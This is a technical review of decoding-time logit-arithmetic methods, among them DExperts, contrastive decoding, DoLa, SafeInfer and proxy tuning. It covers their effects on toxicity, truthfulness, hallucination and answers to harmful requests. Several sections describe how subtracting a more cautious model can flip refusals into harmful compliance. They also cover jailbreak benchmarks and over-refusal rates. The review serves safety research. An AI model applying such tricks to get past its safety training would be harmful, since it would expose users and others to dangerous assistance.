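According to a companion theorem, deliberately bringing out the Waluigi persona and then suppressing it reduces the probability of misaligned outputs more, to a first approximation, than only reinforcing Luigi within the same fixed KL budget. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement alone would need a larger budget for the same reduction. The result applies to small changes in an idealised model and would need experiments on real models before anyone relied on it.

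Lee and colleagues call the Waluigi analysis a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have identified a mechanism in any particular model. The analysis assumes a finite set of outcomes, uses a first-order approximation, and covers one step of generation at a time. The components don't have to be understandable to people or correspond to any circuit inside a network, and "persona", "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are heuristic names for directions in a space of probabilities.

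## Subtracting a worse model with DExperts and contrastive decoding

DExperts is a good first test of the offset formula because Liu and colleagues trained both the expert and the anti-expert, using data that differed mainly in toxicity. They started both models from OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 and trained them on the Jigsaw Unintended Bias dataset, a collection of public comments that human annotators rated for toxicity. The anti-expert was trained on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million comments that none of them had marked. Neither model learned to refuse requests or follow instructions, so "alignment" here only means writing less toxic text.

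DExperts steered a third model, GPT-2 Large, without training it further. It first kept only GPT-2 Large's most probable tokens, enough to make up 90% of the probability, and discarded the rest, as in nucleus sampling. It then added the offset from the expert and anti-expert at a strength of $\alpha = 2$. The offset could therefore change the odds among the remaining tokens but couldn't bring back a discarded one.

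In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", and the toxic model gives "her" a higher probability than "his" as the next word. Neither word is offensive, so a list of banned words would miss the difference, but the offset can use it.

### A combination less toxic than its own expert

Besides toxicity, Liu and colleagues measured fluency, using the text's perplexity under a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Perplexity is high when the model assigns the text a low probability.

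| Model | Average worst score | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, small pair | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| DExperts, large pair | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The combination is far less toxic than the non-toxic expert. If every continuation had the same chance of being toxic, as assumed earlier, about 2.5% of the expert's continuations would be toxic, against 0.55% for DExperts with the large pair. This is possible because the offset depends on how the expert differs from the anti-expert, not on how toxic the expert is by itself. Training on polite comments barely made GPT-2 less toxic, but the gap between the polite model and the rude one was wide, and DExperts doubled it by using a strength of 2.

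Human raters saw a smaller effect. They compared pairs of continuations for 120 prompts and judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, while rating the two equally fluent. The effect may be smaller partly because both models write mostly harmless continuations of innocuous prompts, so the raters often saw little difference in toxicity.

DExperts also worked on GPT-3 Ada, which Liu and colleagues could reach only through OpenAI's API. The API returned the top 100 log-probabilities, and reweighting those 100 tokens cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%. The small expert and anti-expert also needed little training data. About 650 comments for each were enough to reduce toxicity to roughly the level of the strongest rival method.

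### What the non-toxic expert is for

Although the expert achieves little alone, the output is less fluent and less varied without it. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with GPT-2 Large itself, the formula became $(1+\alpha)\,z_L - \alpha\, z_-$. Toxicity still fell a lot, but perplexity rose to 52.0, and the variety of three-word sequences dropped from 0.84 to 0.73 on a scale where 1 means no repetition.

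This is probably because GPT-2 learned from web pages while the anti-expert learned from online comments. Subtracting the anti-expert therefore removes both toxicity and the non-toxic features that distinguish rude comments from web pages, such as length, slang and typical subjects. A non-toxic expert trained on the same kind of comments adds those non-toxic features back, so it acts mostly as a control in DExperts.

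A second experiment, on sentiment, showed a larger difference. Liu and colleagues trained one small model on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, then chose prompts for which all 25 of GPT-2's continuations were negative. Adding the positive model and subtracting the negative one made 36.4% of the continuations positive. Subtracting the negative model alone made only 4.4% positive, though at a lower strength (2.0 instead of 3.2). Lowering the probability of negative text leaves many possible continuations, and most of them aren't positive. The positive model on its own produced positive continuations 43.8% of the time, but it tended to turn every text towards films.

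### Contrastive decoding and its cut-off

Training an anti-expert takes examples of the bad behaviour. Li and colleagues avoided needing such examples by subtracting a smaller model from the same family, for example OPT-125M from OPT-13B, Meta models with 125 million and 13 billion parameters. A token's score is its log-probability under the large model minus its log-probability under the small one, and the program searches for a continuation with a high total score. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, and a token that is much more probable under the large model may reflect something only that model has learned. Human judges rated the results more coherent than text from nucleus sampling about 2.6 times as often as the reverse.

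This score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which causes two kinds of error. First, an implausible token can score too high. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the token "NetMessage" makes no sense in context, and the large model gives it a probability of only $3 \times 10^{-9}$. The small model gives it $8 \times 10^{-14}$, so the ratio is nearly 40,000 and "NetMessage" gets the highest score of all. Second, a token that is easy to predict can score too low. After "unic", both models give about 99% to "orn", which completes "unicorn", so the ratio is close to 1 and worse tokens outscore "orn".

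The plausibility cut-off fixes both errors by keeping only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the large model. It excludes "NetMessage", and "orn" is chosen because no other token passes. When Li and colleagues removed the cut-off, their score for similarity to human text fell from 0.92 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In this example with invented numbers, the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the vocabulary has four tokens. The last two columns show the ratios converted to probabilities.

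| Token | Large model | Small model | Ratio | Without cut-off | With cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.44 | 0.15 | 2.93 | 0.028 | 0.70 |
| "Sydney" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.006 | 0.16 |
| "Melbourne" | 0.059 | 0.09999 | 0.59 | 0.006 | 0.14 |
| "NetMessage" | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 0.960 | 0 |

The large model alone would pick "Sydney" under greedy decoding. The small model makes that mistake even more often, so the subtraction moves "Canberra" to the top, as long as the cut-off (here 0.05) has removed "NetMessage".

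The method also more than doubles the probability of "Melbourne", from 5.9% to 14%. Weights of 1 and −1 sum to zero, so whatever the two distributions have in common cancels, including the low probability of "Melbourne". The later version, with weights of $1+\beta$ and $-\beta$, keeps what they have in common. At $\beta = 1$ it gives "Canberra" 78%, "Sydney" 20% and "Melbourne" 2%. It still needs the cut-off, because without it "NetMessage" would rise from 0.1% to 5.7%.

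### The stronger model sets the limits

The cut-off uses only the stronger model's probabilities, so contrastive decoding can only reorder tokens to which that model already gives a fairly high probability. If the large model had given "Canberra" 4%, no subtraction could have made it the chosen token. If the top token has more than about 91%, the subtraction has no effect, because the other tokens share less than 9% and none of them can reach a tenth of the top probability.

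This can either hurt or help safety. Suppose the stronger model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 95% of the time and "Sorry" 3% of the time. The cut-off removes "Sorry", so the reply has to begin with "Sure", however strongly the weaker model's probabilities favour harm. The truncation in DExperts has the same effect, because "Sure" alone accounts for more than 90% of the probability. The model might still refuse a few words later. If the stronger model instead gives "Sorry" a probability of 95%, the reply has to begin with "Sorry", and the subtraction can't change that.

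The risk is greatest when the stronger model is less certain. A large aligned model might give "Sorry" 80% and "Sure" 15%, while a small aligned model gives them 98% and 1%. Both tokens pass the cut-off. The ratios of the large model's probabilities to the small model's are 0.82 for "Sorry" and 15 for "Sure", so contrastive decoding picks "Sure" about 95% of the time if it samples in proportion to them. Both models usually refuse, but the combination almost always complies because the subtracted model was the more cautious of the two. Someone might well choose such a pair to get more coherent text from a large chat model, though not to improve safety.

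### When the models differ in more than one way

We can rewrite the later version of the formula as $z_E + \beta\,(z_E - z_A)$, which shows that the method adds $\beta$ times the entire difference between the models. It improves honesty or safety only to the extent that this difference consists of dishonesty or harm.

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tested plain contrastive decoding on Meta's first LLaMA models, always subtracting the 7-billion-parameter version. On the open-ended form of TruthfulQA, contrastive decoding raised the 33-billion-parameter version's share of truthful answers from 62.5% to 81.5%. But its share of informative answers fell from 69% to 45%, because it replied "I have no comment" to 62.7% of the questions, up from 38.1%. Chuang and colleagues suspect the increase came from the prompt offering that reply as an option and the larger model following instructions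 better than the smaller one. If so, the subtraction mainly amplified instruction-following, and the truthfulness score rose as a side effect.

The same subtraction made the models worse at mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the 13-billion model's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 9.1% and the 65-billion model's from 51.2% to 44%. Chuang and colleagues argue that the 7-billion model can already reason to some extent, so subtracting it also removes some of the larger model's reasoning. For example, suppose that the next digit should be 7 and both models give it 80%, while a wrong digit, 9, gets 10% from the large model and 5% from the small one. The ratio of the large model's probability to the small one's is 1 for 7 and 2 for 9. The 9 passes the cut-off, so contrastive decoding outputs 9, even though both models gave 7 a much higher probability. With the later weights at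 $\beta = 1$, the 7 would still win, but its odds against the 9 would drop from 8 to 1 to 4 to 1.

Li and colleagues found the same problem with summaries, where subtracting a small model that was already good at summarising gave worse results than subtracting nothing. Very weak models also work poorly. When they subtracted a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, text quality fell because the trigram model's mistakes were so unlike the large model's. The ideal model to subtract would have the stronger model's faults but few of its skills, which is hard to find among ordinary small models.

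### Subtracting a model's earlier layers

Chuang and colleagues' own method, DoLa, is meant to narrow the difference by subtracting a model from itself. A language model normally produces logits only from the last of its many layers, but applying the same final step to an earlier layer gives a rough next-token distribution. If a model is asked for the capital of Washington State, it might give "Seattle" a similar probability at every layer, while "Olympia" becomes more probable only in the later ones. Subtracting an early layer's log-probabilities from the last layer's would then favour "Olympia".

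At each token, DoLa compares the final layer's distribution with those from a group of earlier layers and picks the layer that differs most. It subtracts that layer's log-probabilities from the final layer's and applies the usual cut-off. Because the earlier layers run anyway, this adds only 1% to 8% to decoding time. On LLaMA models, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points.

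DoLa also made the models answer more questions. With the 33-billion-parameter model, "I have no comment" fell from 38.1% to 8.2% of replies, and the share of truthful answers dropped from 62.5% to 56.4%. In one example, the plain model declined to comment on the effects of red shoes, while the model with DoLa answered that they make it more difficult to hide. Which model is better depends on how much worse we consider a false answer than no answer, and people who care about honesty might prefer the plain model here.

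Most of these gains disappeared on other models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. They also found a mistake in the original multiple-choice scoring, which had treated the contrast scores as log-probabilities without normalising them, so an answer's total depended partly on its length. The table shows the percentage of probability each model gave to the correct answers on TruthfulQA.

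| Model | Plain | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B, original scoring | 41 | 64 |
| Llama 1 7B, corrected | 41 | 52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37 | 52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49 | 49 |
| Llama 3 70B | 56 | 56 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 58 | 51 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 63 | 46 |

Only Llama 1 and Pythia improved clearly, and Pythia got worse on a second test of factual accuracy. Da Silva and colleagues found that, in the models they examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stay low and then start to climb at the same layer. An early layer therefore gives right and wrong answers similar probabilities, so subtracting it does little to separate them.

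Results from other tests on newer models are mixed. *DeCoRe* (2024) found no gain from DoLa on the chat version of Llama 3 8B. The model declined to answer about 44% of TruthfulQA's questions without DoLa and 45% with it. *LayerCake* (2025), which chose what to contrast token by token, raised multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA by 3.7 to 6.4 percentage points over greedy decoding, averaged over two Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that contrasting layers usually improves results on a test of factual accuracy but lowered them on Google's Gemma 2 2B. The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the choice of layer.

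Alignment training may make such methods less useful. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their aligned versions 22,267 factual questions. They counted wrong answers given with an average per-token probability of at least 95%. The base models each produced between 38 and 104 of these confident errors, while the aligned models each produced between 560 and 2,061. They also tried five remedies that don't change the weights, including DoLa. None removed more than about 8% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers.

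The cut-off probably explains part of this failure. When a token has a probability of 95%, the cut-off removes every other token, so subtraction can't change the output. In one of the models, Mistral 7B, the correct answer had also fallen far down the ranking whenever the model gave a wrong answer high probability. Contrastive methods can have the most effect when a model splits its probability between a true answer and a false one, and alignment training made such splits less common in these models.

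### Subtracting a model that hallucinates

Another way to isolate dishonesty is to deliberately make a model less accurate and subtract its predictions. *DHI* (2026) describes an earlier method, induce-then-contrast decoding, which makes a copy of the model inaccurate by training it on false statements or giving it a misleading prompt. *HICD* (2025) instead disrupts the model's attention (the mechanism that picks out relevant earlier text), then weights the original predictions by $1+\alpha$ and the disrupted ones by $-\alpha$. Since the copy starts out identical to the original, the two should differ in little besides accuracy.

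Subtraction can still go wrong. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang (2026) points out that a deliberately weakened model may have lost ordinary language skills along with its accuracy. Huang also discusses context-aware decoding, which subtracts the predictions a model makes without a source passage from those it makes with one. This strengthens the passage's influence, so if the passage contains a wrong date, the method makes that date more likely.

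The most thorough tests of this idea use models that describe images, which often mention objects that aren't there. A popular remedy subtracts the predictions the same model makes when given a degraded image. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares this remedy with two simpler options, greedy decoding and sampling with the cut-off but no subtraction. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention at least one absent object.

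| Decoding | LLaVA 1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Subtracting a noisy image, with cut-off | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Cut-off only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

The cut-off alone does better than the cut-off with subtraction, and greedy decoding does best. Another variant hides the most informative parts of the image from the subtracted run. It scored 51.8% on LLaVA, beating the cut-off alone, but random noise of a similar size did as well. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) had already found that the cut-off alone, which makes sampling more like greedy decoding, matched several contrastive methods on yes-or-no questions about images.

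Bendre and colleagues examined LLaVA's internal states to find out why the subtraction did so little. A simple classifier could usually detect from the degraded run's internal state whether an object was in the image. The degraded run therefore still held most of the information that separates a true "yes" from a hallucinated one, and the subtraction largely cancelled that information. The remaining difference shifted the model towards "yes" in 96.5% of the cases where it was already wrongly answering "yes". This part of the study covers one model and one set of questions, so other models may behave differently.

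Results are less negative for models that process sound. In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026), a method that contrasts runs on different versions of the audio raised Qwen2.5-Omni's average on one benchmark from 69.6% with greedy decoding to 82.7%. The same method lowered Audio Flamingo 3's average on another benchmark from 75% to 73.9%.

Truncation can't account for the drop in toxicity with DExperts, because plain GPT-2 and the combination both sampled from the top 90% of GPT-2's distribution. Bendre and colleagues' criticism therefore doesn't apply to DExperts, but it is a reason to doubt any contrastive method that has only beaten unrestricted sampling.

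### Subtracting a harmful model or prompt

In *SAFEINFER*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) applied subtraction to chat models that had already had safety training. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, which made it more likely to begin with "Sure" than with "Sorry". For each token, SafeInfer takes the higher of the chat model's and the harmful copy's log-probabilities, normalises the result and subtracts it with a weight of 0.99. This lowers the scores of tokens that are more likely under the harmful copy than under the chat model. A token gains nothing extra by being especially rare under the harmful copy, which removes the source of the "NetMessage" problem.

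SafeInfer also has a second part, which changes the model's internal state by adding a vector computed from examples of safe answers. Banerjee and colleagues tested the subtraction with and without this part. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful. GPT-4's judgments agreed with those of human experts more than 93% of the time.

| Test set | Llama 2 7B chat | Subtraction only | Full SafeInfer | Mistral 7B Instruct | Subtraction only | Full SafeInfer |
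|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 20.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 65.0 | 22.3 | 21.5 |
| HEx-PHI | 49.1 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 59.1 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| TechHazardQA | 43.0 | 8.9 | 6.1 | 72.4 | 50.6 | 48.3 |
| HarmEval | 21.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 35.1 | 34.6 | 29.1 |

On Llama 2, most of the improvement comes from the subtraction. The harmful copy's training questions came from HarmEval, so the HarmEval results may be too favourable, but the other three test sets show similar drops. Asking for step-by-step instructions raised Llama 2's share of harmful answers on TechHazardQA to 86.9%. Subtraction cut this to 28.3%, and the full method cut it to 16.6%.

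Mistral remained much more dangerous, possibly because it had less safety training, so refusals more often started from a low probability. Subtraction can make a refusal more likely than a harmful answer only if the refusal wasn't too improbable before subtraction. Oddly, subtraction barely changed Mistral's results on HarmEval, even though the harmful copy's training data came from that set.

Self-CD contrasts one model's outputs with and without a safety instruction, instead of contrasting two models, and it needs no harmful training data. In Banerjee and colleagues' tests, it reduced Llama 2's share of harmful answers on HEx-PHI to 4.2%. It was weaker on TechHazardQA, where 20% of Llama 2's answers and 63.6% of Mistral's were still harmful.

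Subtracting a harmful model could cause over-refusal, because the harmful copy has also learned to comply, and subtracting it can make words like "Sure" less likely even when they would begin a harmless answer. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound alarming, full SafeInfer raised Llama 2's over-refusal rate only slightly, from 17.8% to 20.1%. SafeDecoding, a rival method that makes safety warnings more probable, raised it to 80.3%. SafeInfer also barely changed Llama 2's scores on MMLU, a broad exam (46.9% to 46.5%), and GSM8K (22.3% to 22.1%). Mistral's over-refusal rate stayed at 5.2%, but it still answered about a third of HEx-PHI's harmful requests.

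## Proxy tuning on Llama 2 and later models

DExperts steered GPT-2 with two models that differed mainly in toxicity. Liu and colleagues' 2024 work on proxy tuning used the same formula, but with a pair separated by a full course of alignment training. The expert was Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had trained to follow instructions and behave safely, and the anti-expert was its base model, Llama-2-7B. Liu and colleagues used this pair to steer the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base models, with greedy decoding, a strength of 1 and no cut-off.

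Because proxy tuning has no cut-off, it can choose a token to which the large model gives almost no probability, which DExperts and contrastive decoding can't do. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a small expert on maths solutions that put four hash signs before the final answer. More than 99.7% of the proxy-tuned models' solutions used this format, although the large models had never been trained on it. So an offset should also be able to produce a refusal that the base model would almost never begin.

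The table gives the main results for the 70-billion-parameter models, in percent, with the small expert for comparison.

| Test | 7B chat (expert) | 70B base | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, toxic continuations | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, true answers | – | 60.0 | 92.3 | 85.8 |
| TruthfulQA, informative answers | – | 93.6 | 92.8 | 93.8 |
| TruthfulQA, both true and informative | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
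| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| GSM8K, maths problems solved | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |

Liu and colleagues calculate that proxy tuning closed, on average across their tests, 88% of the gap between the 70B base and chat models. It closed the whole gap on toxicity but only about half of it on maths.

### Near-zero toxicity on one test

On ToxiGen, proxy tuning cut the 13B model's toxic continuations from 70.4% to 0.1% and the 70B model's from 67.4% to 0.0%. The chat models also scored 0.0%, so by this measure proxy tuning preserved their level of safety as well as the shift toward it. In the paper's example, the prompt is a list of insults about disabled people, and the proxy-tuned 13B model generates a refusal to continue it and a statement that everyone deserves respect.

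This is close to the best case for an offset. Under the odds rule, the small pair must have learned to suppress whatever the offset is meant to suppress in the large model. Adding another insult to a list takes no skill, and the two large base models did it at almost the same rate. The 7B base model probably did too, in which case its training would have had plenty of toxicity to remove.

The test used 2,800 prompts, 200 for each of 14 demographic groups, with one greedy continuation per prompt. If the true rate of toxic continuations were 0.1%, a run of 2,800 would still contain none about 6% of the time. The result therefore can't distinguish a very safe model from one that fails once in a few thousand prompts. The test also didn't cover sampled answers, and because generation stopped at the first line break, the classifier scored only the text before it.

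A bigger limitation is that ToxiGen's prompts are all the same kind of request. They include no requests for dangerous instructions, no harmful requests disguised as harmless ones, and no harmless requests that a model should answer.

### Is the proxy-tuned model more honest?

At 70B, the proxy-tuned model gave more true answers than the chat model when answering freely, but chose the correct multiple-choice option less often. The gaps were smaller at 13B, where the proxy-tuned model gave true answers 90.5% of the time against the chat model's 87.3%, and chose the correct option 57.4% of the time against 61.6%.

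Liu and colleagues suggest that guiding a model during decoding may preserve its knowledge better than fine-tuning its weights, which can make it forget. If that were the main reason, the proxy-tuned models should also do well on other tests of knowledge, but they mostly don't. One such test is multiple choice. Another is TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, for which Liu and colleagues trained a 7B expert on the task and compared applying its offset to the larger models with training those models directly.

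| TriviaQA, exact matches (%) | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.8 | 45.2 |
| Proxy-tuned with a 7B expert | 55.9 | 62.7 |
| All weights trained | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| LoRA | 66.0 | 75.3 |

LoRA trains small matrices added to the network without changing the original weights. Its lead over full training fits the idea that a model loses some knowledge when all its weights are changed. But proxy tuning doesn't change the large model's weights either, and it didn't beat full training at either size. At 13B it did no better than the 7B expert by itself, which scored 55.8%. These results are an imperfect test of the idea because the training was for trivia, not general helpfulness.

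Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) found similar results in *Nudging*, which tested proxy tuning on 200 questions from each of 11 reasoning and knowledge tests. On Llama 2, proxy tuning averaged 53.2%, compared with 56.7% for the large aligned model. The averages were 61.2% and 74.4% on Google's Gemma 2, and 36.3% and 39.2% on OLMo, an open model family. The aligned models were scored on the full tests, but the scores for Fei and colleagues' own method differed by only about a point between the samples and the full tests, so the 13-point deficit on Gemma 2 is probably real.

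The open-ended TruthfulQA scores also seem to depend on something other than knowledge. The 7B chat model's answers were both true and informative 81.3% of the time, compared with 80.4% for the 13B chat model and 79.6% for the 70B chat model. The 7B model surely knows less than the 70B model, so its higher score must come from how it answers.

### Hedging, prompts and judges

A model can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer, which explains part of the proxy-tuned model's lead in truthfulness over the chat model at 13B and little of it at 70B. Subtracting the share of answers that were both true and informative from the share that were true gives the share that were true but uninformative. At 70B, this share was 7.2% for the proxy-tuned model and 6.2% for the chat model, which accounts for only 1 point of the 6.5-point lead. At 13B, the shares were 8.5% and 6.9%, which accounts for half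 of the 3.2-point lead.

The informativeness score would not detect a milder kind of caution, however. Many TruthfulQA questions rest on a misconception, so an answer that opens by saying there is no scientific evidence for the claim is usually both true and informative. A model that habitually disputes the premise would do well on the open-ended form without any extra knowledge, but the habit would help much less in choosing between four options. I would therefore expect the split that Liu and colleagues found.

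The prompts could matter too. On TruthfulQA, Liu and colleagues gave the chat expert a system prompt that told it to be honest, to explain when a question made no sense and not to share false information. The large base model and the anti-expert did not get this prompt, so the offset combined the effect of the instructions with the effect of training. The rise from 60.0% to 92.3% true answers therefore isn't due to training alone. The comparison with the chat models is still fair, because they got the same system prompt.

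Finally, two classifiers based on GPT-3 scored the open-ended answers, and other judges might have disagreed. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested a different method, a small trained network that adjusts a model's logits. One judge model scored it 1 point above greedy decoding. The same judge with a different prompt scored it 3 points below, and a second judge scored it 21 points below. Sun didn't test proxy tuning, but such variation across judges and prompts makes a 6.5-point lead from a single pair of classifiers look less reliable.

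### Which tokens change, and what the strength setting does

Proxy tuning changed the base model's most probable token at only 18.0% of positions on TruthfulQA, 24.6% on ToxiGen and 13.5% on maths problems. These changes were most common at the start of an answer, but applying the offset only to the first few tokens worked poorly because the base model then tended to repeat itself endlessly.

On TruthfulQA, Liu and colleagues listed the words whose probability rose most when they proxy-tuned the 13B model. These words included "There", usually in "There is no scientific", "common", as in "is a common myth", and "provide", as in "I cannot provide". Such phrases are used to challenge a question or decline to answer it, which supports the explanation based on answering style.

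In the maths solutions, the offset raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up a calculation, and 0.056 to the right, where it gives the result. Liu and colleagues conclude that proxy tuning contributes more to reasoning steps than to facts. The difference could also arise because the base model already gave the result a high probability once the calculation was set up, leaving less room for an increase. Offsets can still supply some facts. One from a small model trained on recent news articles raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about recent events from 54.2% to 56.5%.

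The share of true answers kept rising as the strength of proxy tuning increased, even beyond 0.4, where informativeness peaked. Sun found a much steeper trade-off with contrastive decoding on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Raising its strength from 0.1 to 2.0 increased true answers from 84% to 93% but cut informative ones from 76% to 42%, so the share that were both fell from 66% to 40%. In both experiments, anyone choosing a strength by truthfulness alone would have picked the highest one.

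### Smaller experts and adaptive strength

The 7B expert was already fairly good at TruthfulQA, but a much smaller expert can make a large model less accurate than it was without tuning. In *On Giant's Shoulders* (2024), Fan, Lu and colleagues steered the 13B base model with either Llama-2-7B-chat or the 1.1-billion-parameter chat version of TinyLlama. They also tested their own method, which adjusts the steering strength at every token.

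| TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | 1.1B expert | 7B expert |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 29.0 | 60.0 |
| 13B base model alone | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| Proxy tuning, strength 1 | 31.5 | 61.0 |
| Adaptive strength | 37.1 | 61.6 |

The 13B chat model scored 61.9%, so the base model with the 7B expert's offset nearly matched it. The 1.1B expert's offset lowered the base model's accuracy by almost 15 points, even though training had raised the 1.1B model's own accuracy from 27.4% to 29.0%. If the offset had preserved that improvement, the 13B model would have gained a little.

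A likely reason is that accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first. Training may have changed the 1.1B model's preferences a great deal, in ways that had little to do with the truth, while barely changing its accuracy. Adding the same changes to a model that was often right could make some of its correct answers wrong. So an offset can preserve the logit shift exactly without preserving the small model's gain in honesty.

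The adaptive method assumes that training should move the large model's next-token distribution about as far as it moved the small one's. Write $P$ for the large base model's distribution, $\tilde P$ for the combination's, $Q$ for the small base model's and $Q_{+}$ for the small expert's. At each token the method looks for the strength that minimises

$$\big(\mathrm{KL}(\tilde P\|P)-\mathrm{KL}(Q_{+}\|Q)\big)^2+\big(\mathrm{KL}(P\|\tilde P)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_{+})\big)^2$$

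Both terms measure how far a distribution moves, not whether it moves towards the right answer. That would explain why adaptive strength, which can shrink a harmful offset but can't make it helpful, recovered less than half of the loss with the 1.1B expert.

### Harmful requests to Qwen models

ToxiGen does not measure how proxy-tuned models respond to requests for harmful help. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this while evaluating their competing method, AlignBeam. They steered Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the small aligned model. They also tested top-k contrastive decoding, which applies the subtraction only to the most probable tokens. The table shows the percentage of answers that each test set's judge model classified as harmless.

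| Test set | Base model alone | Proxy tuning | Top-k contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 95.6 | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| JailbreakBench | 81.0 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| HarmBench, standard | 80.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 |
| HarmBench, contextual | 64.5 | 69.4 | 75.8 |
| Sorry-Bench | 55.2 | 68.2 | 69.3 |
| WildJailbreak | 27.6 | 29.4 | 31.1 |

Proxy tuning made the model safer on every set, but mostly by modest amounts. AdvBench consists of openly harmful requests, and the base model already answered nearly all of them safely. WildJailbreak hides the harmful request inside a longer text, and about 70% of the proxy-tuned model's answers to it were still harmful. Direct alignment doesn't solve that problem either, since 38% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers on WildJailbreak were harmful in the same paper.

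Top-k contrastive decoding did slightly better than proxy tuning on five of the six sets, and AlignBeam beat both on all but JailbreakBench. Proxy tuning and top-k contrastive decoding differed most on contextual HarmBench, by about four of its 62 prompts. Chawla and colleagues argue that their method, AlignBeam, does better because the other two subtract a fixed "unsafe" direction. This seems doubtful, because both of those methods recompute the difference between the models at every token.

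The base model's scores probably overstate its safety, because a judge counts incoherent text as harmless and base models sometimes produce it in response to harmful requests. Proxy tuning's real benefit could therefore be larger than the table shows. However, the experiments drew three candidate answers per request, and AlignBeam uses a small judge model to choose the safest. If proxy tuning's answers went through the same selection, a single answer would be less safe than these figures indicate.

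The effect on over-refusal is less clear. Chawla and colleagues report that over-refusal on XSTest rose from 26% to about 37% with proxy tuning, and by similar amounts with the other two methods. But elsewhere they describe the same score as agreement with the expected behaviour, in which case a rise would be an improvement.

A second experiment varied the size of the aligned model and used Qwen2.5-7B-Base as the large model. The figures are again percentages of harmless answers.

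| Test set | Base model alone | Proxy tuning, 0.5B expert | Proxy tuning, 7B expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 79.4 | 91.0 | 97.5 |
| HarmBench, standard | 47.3 | 62.3 | 88.6 |
| HarmBench, contextual | 40.3 | 53.2 | 87.1 |
| Sorry-Bench | 30.5 | 50.9 | 70.2 |
| WildJailbreak | 20.1 | 22.0 | 31.5 |

The 7B column provides little evidence about transfer between sizes. If the anti-expert is the base model being steered, as it would be under Liu and colleagues' recipe, the two cancel at a strength of 1, leaving only the aligned 7B model. The 0.5B column does test transfer between sizes, and there more than a third of the answers on standard HarmBench were still harmful. One possible reason is the problem predicted by the odds rule. A 0.5B base model may be too incoherent to give many harmful answers, so its alignment training has less to suppress.

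### Reasoning models and blends without an anti-expert

Recent work takes the offset from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) steers Qwen2.5-32B with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, 21 times smaller. This improved the large model's results by 21.5% in relative terms, and by 24.2% when the small model was also trained to correct the large one's errors. All six benchmarks cover maths, science or coding, so they don't measure whether steering preserves the large model's refusals or honesty. The offset carries over everything that reasoning training did to the small model, including any effect on its safety.

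Several newer safety methods drop the anti-expert and blend the large model's probabilities with those of a small safe model. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) tested a fixed blend of Llama-2-13B-chat with a 1.1B model trained to recover after an attacker has written the opening of a harmful answer. Giving the small model a large weight badly damaged the large model's maths, and a small weight didn't stop the attack. An anti-expert would have cancelled some of the small model's lack of skill, but a blend has nothing to offset it. The paper's method instead tracks how often the small model's proposed tokens are accepted and favours safety when agreement is low.

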